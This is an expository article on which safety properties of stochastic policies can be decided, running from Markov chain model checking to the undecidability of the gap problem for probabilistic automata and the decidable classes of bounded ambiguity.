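# Which safety properties of learned stochastic policies can be decided: checkable classes of probabilistic verification

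## Policies, Markov chains and what it means to certify a property

Probabilistic verification is the branch of computer science that seeks guarantees about systems that behave partly at random, such as a network that loses messages or a robot whose grip sometimes slips. Its central method, probabilistic model checking, uses a mathematical model of the system to compute the probability that the system meets a precise requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, dates the basic algorithms to the 1980s and covers applications including airbag controllers, pacemakers and computer security. Researchers now apply the same methods to learned behaviour, such as how a neural network chooses actions.

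There is provably no algorithm that can determine, for every probabilistic system, whether someone can drive it into a bad state, even if the algorithm only has to tell "very likely" from "unlikely". Algorithms do exist for many narrower questions, and some are fast. The easiest case is a fixed policy in a small world whose probabilities are all known.

### A robot, a box and a retry loop

The usual model of an agent acting under chance is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and for every state and action a known probability for each possible next state. The agent sees which state it is in. Take a warehouse robot that has to put a box on a shelf:

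| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| lift | push | done 0.48, slip 0.5, drop 0.02 |
| slip | retry | lift 0.8, drop 0.2 |
| slip | call for help | done 1 |
| done | wait | done 1 |
| drop | wait | drop 1 |

In the *slip* state, the box hangs half off the shelf. *Drop* is the unsafe state, and *done* means that the box is on the shelf or a human has taken it over.

A *policy*, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. It may choose actions at random, and it may use memory. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. "Always retry" gives a chain on the same four states. "Retry once, then call for help" needs one bit of memory, so its chain must track both that bit and the state. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the general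 construction in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, combining each state with each setting of the memory and the last action taken. A policy with finite memory in a finite MDP therefore always yields a finite chain. With unlimited memory, the chain may need a separate state for each of infinitely many possible histories.

All of this applies whether an engineer wrote the policy or a training run produced it. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes how a tool builds the chain for a neural network without anyone having to understand the weights. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more.

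The requirement must be stated as precisely as the model. The usual language for this is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which states bounds on the probability of events along a run. Its main operators are F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). "The robot drops the box with probability at most 0.15" becomes P≤0.15 [F drop]. This is a *reachability property*, which bounds the probability of ever entering a labelled set of states. Gross gives the examples P≤0.01 [F collision] and P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal], which both sound like "don't crash", but a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the first and fails the second because it never reaches the goal.

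The operators can also have step limits. For example, F≤3 drop means that the box falls within three steps. A property with a limit fixed in advance has a *bounded horizon*. Without a limit, the horizon is unbounded and the property covers all future steps.

### Solving the example

Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching *drop* from state s when the robot always retries. From *drop* that probability is 1 and from *done* it is 0. Everywhere else it is the average over the next states:

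x(lift) = 0.02 + 0.5 · x(slip)

x(slip) = 0.2 + 0.8 · x(lift)

Substituting the lower line into the upper one gives x(lift) = 0.12 + 0.4 · x(lift), so x(lift) = 0.2 and x(slip) = 0.36. The robot drops only one box in fifty on a single push but one in five overall, because most of the risk comes from the loop.

The averaging equations don't force x(done) to be zero. The equation for *done* is x(done) = x(done), which any number satisfies, and if x(done) were 1, setting every state to 1 would solve the whole system. Before solving the equations, model checkers therefore search the graph for states that cannot reach the target and set their values to zero.

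The same method works for other policies. If the robot tosses a fair coin in *slip* to choose between retrying and calling for help, halving the retry terms in the equations gives a risk of 0.0875. Retrying once and then calling for help gives 0.128, and never retrying gives 0.02.

For a bounded horizon there is nothing to solve. Let p(k, s) be the probability of reaching *drop* from s within k steps. It starts at 0 for *lift* and *slip*, and each further step applies the same averages to the values from the step before. For the policy that always retries, starting in *lift*:

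| Steps k | Probability of a drop within k steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 0.168 |
| 6 | 0.1872 |
| 10 | 0.19795 |
| 20 | 0.19998 |

The distance to 0.2 is multiplied by 0.4 every two steps. This policy meets a limit of 0.15 over three steps but exceeds it over four. The property "strictly below 0.2" holds for every finite number of steps but fails over the unbounded horizon.

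*Value iteration*, a popular way to approximate the unbounded answer, repeats the step-by-step calculation until the numbers settle, but it is hard to tell when they have. In a four-state example from Forejt and colleagues, the true value is 0.75, and a program that stops when no number changes by as much as 0.001 returns 0.74849, which is off by more than 0.001. That error is harmless, but *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of about forty states with a much larger one. The lowest and highest probabilities over all policies in that model are 1/3 and 2/3, but value iteration with the naive stopping rule returned 0.247 and 0.500, because the numbers change so little at each step that they appear to have converged.

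### Decidable, and at what price

A question is *decidable* if some algorithm halts with the right answer on every input, however long it takes. Complexity theory classifies decidable questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. P contains those that an algorithm can answer in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Each class includes the one before it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE, but they are all decidable, so a computer with enough time and memory could solve them. For an undecidable question, no amount of time or memory would let an algorithm answer correctly on every input.

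The robot's question is among the easier ones to decide. For a fixed finite-memory policy in a known finite model, the chain is finite, and unbounded reachability probabilities can be found by solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do exactly in polynomial time. The rest of PCTL adds little difficulty. As *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) explains, a checker evaluates a compound formula piece by piece, computes each step-bounded "until" by recursion, and solves one linear system for each unbounded "until". The recursion takes time proportional to the step limit.

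*Chosen inputs*, a *hidden state*, the *size of the state space* and an *unknown model* can each make a problem harder than this.

**Chosen inputs.** A user, an attacker or another vehicle, rather than the policy's designer, may pick what happens next, so the check has to cover every way of choosing. If the chooser can see the state, some memoryless policy without randomness always achieves the highest probability of reaching a target, and Hartmanns and colleagues give the linear program that finds this probability in polynomial time. If an enemy controls the robot's choice in *slip*, the worst case is 0.2, from always retrying. If the chooser has to commit to a sequence of inputs without seeing the state, the model is a *probabilistic automaton*, a finite machine that reads a word and moves at random at each letter. Its definition is almost the same as an MDP's, but some questions about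 it are undecidable.

**Hidden state.** In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, and several states may produce the same one. The best it can do is keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed. If the policy is already fixed and has finite memory, partial observability doesn't make verification harder, because the verifier has the full model and the combined system is still a finite chain. Searching over policies is harder. Deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy meets a given bound is NP-complete; it is in NP because one can guess the policy and check it with linear equations. If arbitrary policies are allowed, the question is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states, and undecidable when there is no horizon.

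The undecidability theorem rules out a method that works on every POMDP, but some POMDPs are still tractable. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In one variant, someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts. A player who could see the trees would win with probability 0.66574. For players who cannot, the model checker Storm computed lower and upper bounds that agree to all the digits shown, 0.65986.

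**Size of the state space.** An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is practical only while that number is manageable. The tutorial by Forejt and colleagues reports that an ordinary computer of the time handled a network-protocol model with 1.87 million states in under half a minute. But the number of states multiplies with every added variable, and sixty yes-or-no variables allow more than 10^18 combinations. If the state includes real numbers, such as a position or a speed, the space is infinite and the linear equations become integral equations, for which the easy methods for finite chains do not carry over.

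**Unknown model.** So far we have assumed that every probability is known. In the fruit game, the players win with probability 0.6314 with optimal play and a fair die. Volk and colleagues let each face's probability lie anywhere between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, and the best achievable winning probability ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961. An MDP with interval probabilities is still finite, and tools can still check it, but the resulting range may be too wide to use. The warehouse robot example has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the real gripper drops the box in one push out of twenty instead of one in fifty, and succeeds correspondingly less often, the risk is 0.25. Solving the original equations more carefully would not reveal this.

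### Three kinds of guarantee

Certifying a property means giving someone else good reason to believe that the bound holds in the model. People use "verified" for at least three strengths of justification.

An *exact* guarantee gives the true value as a fraction, and only an exact answer settles a borderline case like "strictly below 0.2". It requires rational arithmetic throughout, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds. On the slow model described above, Hartmanns and colleagues also ran nine floating-point linear-programming solvers. Linear programming is exact in theory, but all nine solvers went wrong once the model was large enough. Exact arithmetic returned correct answers but took longer.

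*Sound bounds* give an interval that certainly contains the true value. An upper bound is much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone claims that the always-retrying robot's risk is at most 0.21 from *lift* and 0.37 from *slip*. Substituting these numbers into the right-hand sides of the two equations gives 0.205 and 0.368. Neither result exceeds the number claimed, which is enough to prove the claim. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) develop such certificates for all finite MDPs in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. For lower bounds, reversing the inequality is not enough, because the false solution with 1 in every state would pass that test. Their lower-bound certificates therefore include a second number for each state, which bounds its distance from the target and identifies states like *done* that cannot reach it.

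A certificate lets one check a result without trusting the program that produced it. Chatterjee and colleagues list four ways in which a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, floating-point error, and faults in third-party libraries. In their approach, a fast but fallible tool computes the result, and a small checker, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, confirms it. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) instead proves the algorithm itself correct, with rounding always in the safe direction.

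A *statistical* guarantee comes from running the system many times and counting how often an event occurs. It is an interval with a stated chance of being wrong, which is separate from the risk the interval describes. If the probability that a box falls is estimated as "between 0.19 and 0.21, with 95% confidence", the interval describes the risk of a fall, and the confidence level limits the chance that the estimate misses. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for a sufficient number of runs, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), to get an estimate within ε of the true value with an error probability of at most δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, which makes sampling attractive for very large models. However, an interval ten times narrower takes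 a hundred times as many runs.

The stated error probability also has to be correct, and Budde and colleagues found that many tools err more often than their stated probability, usually because they use a textbook formula that relies on the bell curve. If the real risk is 0.02 and a tester watches fifty runs, there is a 36% chance of seeing no failures, and the formula then gives an interval containing only zero, at any confidence level. Unbounded properties are harder to test because every simulation has to stop. A simulation that checks whether something happens "within 20 steps" can stop after 20. To check whether it "ever" happens, the program must recognise that the run has entered a part of the chain from which the bad state can't be reached, which in general requires some knowledge of the chain's structure and a memory of the states visited.

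## Why the gap problem for probabilistic automata is undecidable

Suppose an operator who cannot see the warehouse robot must send it a complete list of commands in advance, using only *go* and *help*. On *go*, the robot pushes if it is in *lift* and retries if it is in *slip*. On *help*, it calls for help if it is in *slip*. Otherwise a command has no effect. The list "go, help" leads to a drop with probability 0.02, "go, go" with probability 0.12, and twenty *go*s in a row with probability 0.19998. Longer lists can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 0.2, but no list reaches it.

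The robot and its two commands form a probabilistic automaton. Such an automaton has finitely many states, including a start state, and a finite alphabet of letters. Each pair of a state and a letter determines a probability distribution over next states. Some states are *accepting*. In verification these are often the bad states, so here the only accepting state is *drop*. For an automaton A and a word w, the acceptance probability A(w) is the probability that A is in an accepting state after reading w. One computes it by multiplying the letters' transition probability matrices in the order of the word. The *value* of A is the least upper bound of A(w) over all words, which is 0.2 for the robot.

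The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold. Some words might have probabilities extremely close to the threshold, so the *gap problem* relaxes the task to allow for near misses. For example, an algorithm must answer "yes" if the automaton's value, the supremum of its acceptance probabilities over all words, is at least 0.99, and "no" if it is at most 0.01. For values in between, it may give any answer or run forever. The gap problem is still undecidable, both for these thresholds and for any other pair strictly between 0 and 1.

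### Who proved it

Michael Rabin introduced probabilistic automata in 1963. Rote (2024) traces the later history in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that emptiness is undecidable. Azaria Paz reproduced their proof in a 1971 monograph, and most later papers credit Paz with it, although Paz had credited Nasu and Honda. Volker Claus published a simpler version in a German textbook, also in 1971.

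Condon and Lipton (1989) later proved the gap result by a different method in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, Lipton (2009) recalls that Anne Condon posed the problem in terms of products formed from two matrices. She asked whether some product has a certain entry above 2/3 or whether that entry always stays below 1/3. Lipton first guessed that this had to be decidable because similar problems were.

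*Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) gives a short proof of the gap theorem. One step is flawed, but Rote's survey shows how to repair it.

### From matching words to a threshold

The proof starts from *Post's Correspondence Problem*, a puzzle with dominoes. Each domino has a word on top and a word at the bottom, and there are unlimited copies of each. The question is whether some non-empty row of dominoes spells the same word along the top as along the bottom. No algorithm can answer this for every set of dominoes, because dominoes can encode the steps of a computer program in such a way that a match exists exactly when the program halts. Here is a small set that does have a match:

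| Domino | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The row 1, 3, 2, 3 spells 101110011 both ways.

A probabilistic automaton with three states, *start*, *yes* and *no*, can turn a binary word into a probability. When it reads a bit in *start*, it stays there with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves permanently to *yes* if the bit is 1 or to *no* if the bit is 0. It therefore leaves *start* on the i-th bit with probability 1/2^i, so the probability of ending in *yes* is the word read as a binary fraction. For 1011, this is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 11/16.

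The automaton can also process a domino's whole top word in one step, with domino numbers as its input letters. For domino 3, with 011 on top, it stays in *start* with probability 1/8, moves to *yes* with probability 3/8 and to *no* with probability 4/8. It accepts a row w with probability φ(w), the top of the row read as a binary fraction. A similar automaton accepts with probability ψ(w), the bottom read the same way.

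**Testing equality.** Now toss a fair coin to choose between running the top automaton as it is and running the bottom one with its verdict reversed, so that it accepts unless it ends in *yes*. The combined automaton accepts with probability

A(w) = ½·φ(w) + ½·(1 − ψ(w)) = ½ + ½·(φ(w) − ψ(w)),

which is exactly 1/2 when the two fractions agree. For the row 1, 3 the fractions are 11/16 and 23/32, so A(w) is 0.484375. For 1, 3, 2, 3 both are 371/512, so A(w) is 0.5.

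Two kinds of rows can give equal binary fractions without solving the puzzle. The first kind gives words that differ only in trailing zeros. For example, the row 1, 3, 2 spells 101110 on top and 1011100 at the bottom. Rote prevents this by putting an extra 1 after every bit on every domino. The second kind is the empty row, which is excluded by adding a new start state that does not accept.

To replace "equal to 1/2" with "at least 1/4", we build an automaton that runs two independent copies of A on the same word and accepts if the first accepts and the second does not. Its acceptance probability is A(w)·(1 − A(w)), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if A(w) = 1/2. For the row 1, 3, it is about 0.24976. A match therefore exists exactly when this automaton accepts some word with probability at least 1/4, so it is undecidable whether such a word exists.

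The last stage of the proof needs a word accepted with probability strictly greater than the threshold. Rote points out that the undecidability of this "more than" question doesn't follow from that of the "at least" and "equal to" questions, contrary to Fijalkow's argument. The automaton just built is a counterexample because it accepts no word with probability above 1/4, so the answer to the "more than" question is always no.

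The repair goes back to Nasu and Honda. After m letters, every probability in the automaton is a multiple of a small unit that depends only on m. The repair adds a side branch that contributes exactly one such unit to the acceptance probability. Words that were below the threshold were below it by at least one unit, so they still don't exceed it, but words that were exactly at the threshold now do. Mixing in an automaton that always accepts then moves the threshold to 1/2.

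### Turning "slightly over one half" into "almost certain"

So far, the undecidable question depends on a very small difference in probability. Fijalkow's next automaton, which comes from earlier work by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj, widens that difference into a gap.

The automaton has five states, *start*, *left*, *right*, *win* and *lose*, and two letters, *check* and *sim*. Only *win* is accepting. A *check* in *start* leads to *left* or *right* with equal probability. Each *sim* keeps the automaton in *left* with probability x, or in *right* with probability 1 − x, and otherwise returns it to *start*, where *sim* has no effect. A *check* in *left* leads to *win*, and a *check* in *right* leads to *lose*. Once in *win* or *lose*, the automaton stays there.

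Consider the word that consists of N rounds, each a *check* followed by n *sim*s. A round ends in *left* with probability p = ½·xⁿ and in *right* with probability q = ½·(1 − x)ⁿ. Otherwise the automaton is back in *start* and has lost nothing. Adding up the rounds gives an acceptance probability of

p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)^(N−1)).

The exponent is N − 1 because a round only counts once the next *check* arrives.

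For x = 0.6 and n = 10, p is about 0.00302 and q about 0.0000524. More than 99.6% of rounds are inconclusive, but 98.3% of the rest end in *left*. After 1,024 rounds, there is a 4.3% chance that every round has been inconclusive, and the acceptance probability is 0.941. For x = 0.5, p and q are equal, so the acceptance probability never exceeds 0.5, regardless of the number of rounds.

| n | Rounds (2ⁿ) | Acceptance, x = 0.6 | Acceptance, x = 0.5 |
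|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.665 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.941 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.9997 | 0.316 |

The value is therefore 1 for every x above 1/2, although no single word is certain to win. If x is 1/2 or less, *left* is never more likely than *right*, so no word wins with probability above 1/2. For x = 0.501, getting close to certainty with this scheme takes an n of about a thousand and more than 10^290 rounds.

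The proof ends by replacing x with the automaton A from the domino puzzle. Instead of the letter *sim*, the word now contains a row w of dominoes and an end marker. In *left*, the new automaton runs A on w and stays if A accepts. In *right*, it runs A on w and stays if A does not accept. If some row has A(w) above 1/2, repeating that row brings the value to 1. If no row does, the value is at most 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish these two cases would therefore solve every domino puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

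The *value-1 problem*, which asks whether an automaton has value exactly 1, is undecidable for the same reason. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a similar question, whether some strategy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, is decidable. The two questions have different answers for the amplifier with x = 0.6, which has value 1 even though every word leaves some chance of failure.

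### The proof by coin tosses

Condon and Lipton's proof, as Rote presents it, produces the gap directly. It uses a *two-counter machine*, a computer with a finite program and two counters that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them halts. The input word is meant to be a transcript of a halting run, repeated many times. An ordinary finite automaton can check nearly everything about a transcript, but it can't check that the counter values are right from one step to the next, because it can't count without limit.

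The automaton solves this by tossing coins. To compare two blocks of lengths i and j, it tosses one coin 2i times, another 2j times, and two more i + j times each. A coin is "lucky" if it shows heads every time. If the lengths are equal, all four coins are equally likely to be lucky. If they differ, the coin for the shorter block is tossed the fewest times, so it is the most likely to be lucky. The automaton also compares the lengths modulo 12. Unequal lengths that pass this check differ by at least 12, which makes the verdict "different" at least 2^11 times as likely as "same".

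Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the automaton needs many copies of the transcript. It accepts if a copy passes every comparison before ten copies have failed every comparison. If the machine halts, the automaton accepts some word with probability above 0.99; otherwise, it accepts every word with probability at most 0.01. The same construction can bring these bounds arbitrarily close to 1 and 0.

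This means no algorithm can approximate the value with a guaranteed error below 0.5. Always guessing 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

### A search can find danger but cannot rule it out

A simple search will find a dangerous input if one exists. It lists all words in order of length, computes each acceptance probability exactly, and stops at the first word whose probability exceeds the threshold. If no such word exists, the search never ends, and the tester never learns whether a later word would exceed the threshold.

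No algorithm can always halt with the verdict "safe" when the value is at most 0.01 and never give that verdict when the value is at least 0.99. Running such an algorithm in parallel with the search would solve the gap problem. No algorithm can compute a safe stopping length for the search from the automaton's description either. For Condon and Lipton's construction, Rote estimates that a halting run of m steps needs about 5·4^(m²) copies of its transcript, which is about 8 × 10^60 copies for ten steps. No computable function of the program bounds m, because m is the number of steps the program takes to halt.

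Many individual automata are still easy to certify. For example, the operator without a camera can't raise the robot's risk above 0.2, because even an operator who could see everything couldn't. But any sound certification method will fail to reach a verdict on some safe automata.

Keeping the automaton small doesn't restore decidability. Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* constructs a single automaton with seven states and at most six letters for which emptiness is undecidable when only the starting distribution varies. This result concerns exact thresholds and has little bearing on safety margins. Each letter in the construction shrinks any deviation from the threshold of 1/7 by a factor of a hundred, so all long words have an acceptance probability close to 1/7. Turning such tiny differences into a gap still requires an amplifier, which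 adds states.

### Which policies the theorem covers

The theorem depends on the input being arbitrarily long and on whoever chooses it not seeing the state. If either condition is dropped, the question becomes decidable. When the input has at most n letters, there are finitely many inputs to try, and when the chooser sees the state, the model is an MDP, whose worst case is easy to compute.

The theorem also does not apply to a fixed policy with finite memory in a known finite model, even if the policy is a neural network, because there are no choices to search over. It does apply if the same network also takes commands from someone who can't see the state and can send any number of them. The commands are then the letters, and the network and its environment together form the automaton.

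Some questions about such systems remain easy to decide even when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Fijalkow notes that one can decide in polynomial time whether two automata accept every word with the same probability, so one can check whether a replacement component carries exactly the same risk as the old one on every input.

A certifier can also assume that the chooser sees everything. This gives a valid upper bound on the worst case, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio give the example of one player who tosses a coin and hides it while another guesses. A standard model checker considers every scheduler, including those whose guess depends on the hidden coin, so it reports that the guesser can win with probability 1, when the true figure is 1/2. To avoid this, one can allow only *distributed* schedulers, in which each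 component decides from what it can observe itself. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can then compute or approximate the highest probability of reaching a set of states in general. This follows from the gap theorem, because one component can simulate the automaton while another picks letters without seeing its state. For systems of agents that share little information, standard tools therefore give safe overestimates that no algorithm can always tighten to the true value.

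### Reaching a target and staying safe

A probabilistic automaton is a POMDP in which every observation is the same. Since the observations carry no information, a strategy can only follow a sequence of actions fixed in advance, which is a word. An algorithm for all POMDPs would have to work on these "blind" ones too. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) used this connection in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* to show that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in a POMDP, even to within 1/3. The difficulty arises because there is no limit on how many steps reaching the target may take. When rewards are discounted over time, as in much of reinforcement learning, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable total to any precision, because rewards after enough steps barely change it.

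Unlike the best chance of reaching a target, the best chance of staying safe forever can be approximated in every POMDP, even though each objective is the negation of the other. Fijalkow and colleagues draw this contrast, citing *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* by Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), a short version of which appeared as a book chapter in 2025.

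The algorithm first finds every set of states from which some strategy is certain to avoid the bad state, even if the agent knows only that it is somewhere in the set. This is possible because there are finitely many sets of states and the property is decidable for each. The algorithm then tracks the agent's beliefs step by step. Whenever a belief assigns such a set a probability of at least 1 − ε, the algorithm stops exploring that branch and counts it as safe, which introduces an error of at most ε.

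In one of the paper's examples, an agent keeps receiving the same signal and grows more confident that it is in a harmless state. Its confidence is 1/2 after one signal, 4/5 after two and 13/14 after three. It never reaches 1, so an algorithm that required certainty would never stop. With ε = 1/8, the paper's algorithm stops at the third signal.

The method terminates because the agent can't hold beliefs that aren't nearly safe indefinitely without reaching the bad state. From any such belief, its chance of eventually reaching that state is at least some fixed positive number, whatever the agent does. An agent trying to reach a target, by contrast, can continue indefinitely without either succeeding or failing. In the amplifier, a round with neither a win nor a loss returns to *start* without penalty, so we can't infer from a failure to win so far what a longer word might achieve.

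For a POMDP with five states and ε = 0.01, the fixed positive number in the proof can be as small as about 10^−173, so the proof gives no useful limit on the running time. Algorithms can also only approximate the best chance of staying safe, because deciding whether that chance meets an exact threshold is undecidable too.

Whether a certifier benefits from the positive result depends on who is choosing and what they want:

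| Who chooses without seeing the state | What they want | Can an algorithm always approximate their best result? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer looking for a policy | to avoid a bad state forever | yes |
| A designer looking for a policy | to reach a goal | no |
| An attacker sending inputs | to cause a bad state | no |
| An attacker sending inputs | to keep the system from its goal forever | yes |

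The result about staying safe helps a designer who wants to know how safe the best possible policy would be. A certifier usually has a finished policy and has to show that no sequence of inputs will make it fail, which means bounding the highest probability of reaching the bad state over all input sequences. The gap theorem shows that this problem is undecidable in general. The certifier therefore needs to limit the input's length, assume that the inputs are chosen with knowledge of the state, or use a special class of models, such as automata with few accepting runs per word or POMDPs in which a known state stays known.

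## Automata with limited ambiguity

The gap problem becomes decidable for automata that have few ways of accepting any word. A *run* on a word is a sequence of states that the automaton can pass through while reading it. A run is accepting if it begins in the start state and ends in an accepting state. The word's acceptance probability is the sum of the probabilities of its accepting runs. *Ambiguity* measures how fast the number of accepting runs can grow with the length of the word.

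| Class | Accepting runs on a word of length n |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous | at most 1 |
| Finitely ambiguous | at most a constant k |
| Linearly ambiguous | at most a constant times n |
| Polynomially ambiguous | at most a polynomial in n |
| Exponentially ambiguous | no polynomial limit |

Each of the first four classes contains the ones above it, and the last takes in everything else.

*When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of an unambiguous automaton. On the letter *a*, the automaton stays in its start state with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls into a dead end. On *b*, it moves from the start state to an accepting state and stays there. It accepts n *a*s followed by a *b* with probability 1/2ⁿ, through a single run. If we make the dead end the accepting state instead, the probability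 becomes 1 − 1/2ⁿ. This version is linearly ambiguous because the word now has n accepting runs, one for each *a* at which the automaton could have fallen into the dead end.

The warehouse robot is linearly ambiguous. On any list of commands, only one sequence of states keeps the box in play, and each *go* adds one run in which the robot drops it, so a list with twenty *go*s has twenty accepting runs. The amplifier from the undecidability proof is exponentially ambiguous. The letters *check, sim* can take it from *start* back to *start* through either *left* or *right*, so n inconclusive rounds have 2ⁿ different histories.

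An automaton is exponentially ambiguous exactly when it has a double loop like this one, meaning a state with two different runs back to itself on the same word. The state must be reachable and able to lead to acceptance. To test for finite ambiguity, one looks for two different states p and q and a single word that can take the automaton from p to p, from p to q and from q to q. In the robot, *lift*, *drop* and the word "go, go" fit this pattern. An algorithm can search for both patterns by following two or three runs at once. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Ambiguity Problems on Automata and Directed Graphs* (Drabik, Dürr and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing for polynomial ambiguity takes time quadratic in the size of the automaton, and testing for finite ambiguity takes cubic time.

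### A constant number of runs

Even the exact emptiness problem is decidable for finitely ambiguous automata. *Probabilistic automata of bounded ambiguity* (Fijalkow, Riveros and Worrell, 2020) proves this by shortening words. In an automaton with n states and at most k accepting runs per word, the accepting runs of a word can be in at most nᵏ combinations of states. If the word is longer than nᵏ letters, some combination must occur after two different letters. When the letters between those two points are deleted, every run is still accepting, and the runs stay distinct because two that differed only in the deleted part would have formed a double loop. Each run's probability is now a product of fewer factors, so the acceptance probability cannot fall.

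Some word of at most nᵏ letters therefore reaches the automaton's value, and an algorithm only has to try finitely many words. (The robot never reaches its value of 0.2, so it can't be finitely ambiguous.) The constant k can itself be exponential in n, but a second argument in the same paper limits the length to n! in every case. The cost of deciding whether some word exceeds a threshold depends on the number of runs:

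| Accepting runs per word | Complexity of emptiness |
|---|---|
| at most 2 | quasi-polynomial time |
| at most a fixed k | in NP |
| at most the number of states | PSPACE-complete |
| any constant | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

Quasi-polynomial running times, such as n^(log n), grow slightly faster than polynomial ones. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

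The third row is hard because an automaton can begin by picking one of many deterministic machines at random. It accepts a word with probability 1 only if every machine accepts that word, and deciding whether such a word exists is PSPACE-complete. For a fixed k, Fijalkow and colleagues approximate the value to any relative precision in polynomial time. But when k can grow with the automaton, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of roughly the square root of the number of states, unless P = NP.

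### Cutting off the long runs

With linear ambiguity, a longer word can gain probability by adding runs, so the shortening argument fails. Emptiness is undecidable for this class. Much of the domino proof needs only linear ambiguity, because the automaton that turns a binary word into a fraction is linearly ambiguous, but running two copies side by side makes the ambiguity quadratic. Daviaud and colleagues proved undecidability for linear ambiguity using two-counter machines. They build two automata that accept a word with equal probability if it is a correct transcript of a halting run, while the first accepts every other word with higher probability than the second. No ambiguity class lies between the decidable and undecidable cases, because an automaton that is not finitely ambiguous has at least linearly many runs. Bell's *Polynomially Ambiguous Probabilistic Automata on Restricted Languages*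 (2019) shows that emptiness remains undecidable for polynomially ambiguous automata even if the letters must come in a fixed order, such as all the *a*s before all the *b*s.

These results all concern exact thresholds. For polynomially ambiguous automata, Daviaud and colleagues prove that the gap problem with low threshold 1/2 and high threshold 1/2 + ε is decidable.

The proof replaces the automaton A with an automaton A′ that works like A but rejects any run that reaches an (N + 1)-th random choice. A random choice is a step with more than one possible next state. A′ tracks the number of choices by keeping a separate copy of A's states for each count. Each choice has at most as many outcomes as A has states, so the number of accepting runs on a word is bounded regardless of the word's length. A′ is therefore finitely ambiguous, and its emptiness problem is decidable.

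Suppose N is large enough that the rejected runs have a total probability of at most ε on every word. Then

A′(w) ≤ A(w) ≤ A′(w) + ε.

If A′ accepts some word with probability above 1/2, so does A. Otherwise, A accepts every word with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

It remains to find N. Let α be the largest transition probability below 1. A run with m random choices has probability at most αᵐ. The harder step is to show that the number of accepting runs with exactly m choices is at most some polynomial P(m), regardless of the length of the word. Group the states into components, so that the states within a component can all reach one another. On any given word there is at most one run between two states of the same component, because two would create a double loop. Only a limited number of runs can therefore be inside a component at once, and most of the branching has to consist of runs that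 leave it for good. A run can leave only as many components as there are. The total probability lost on any word is then at most

P(N+1)·α^(N+1) + P(N+2)·α^(N+2) + …,

which tends to zero as N grows, because the powers of α shrink faster than any polynomial grows.

For example, suppose α is 1/2, at most m + 1 accepting runs have m random choices, and the permitted error is 0.01. The sum of (m + 1)/2^m over all m above N is (N + 3)/2^N. This is 0.0127 for N = 10 and 0.0068 for N = 11, so it is enough to consider runs with at most 11 random choices, however long the word is.

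With exponential ambiguity the same sum can diverge, because 2ᵐ runs of probability 1/2ᵐ contribute a total of 1 for every m. In the amplifier with x = 0.6 and n = 10, most of the winning probability comes from runs with hundreds of inconclusive rounds, so a low limit on random choices would discard it.

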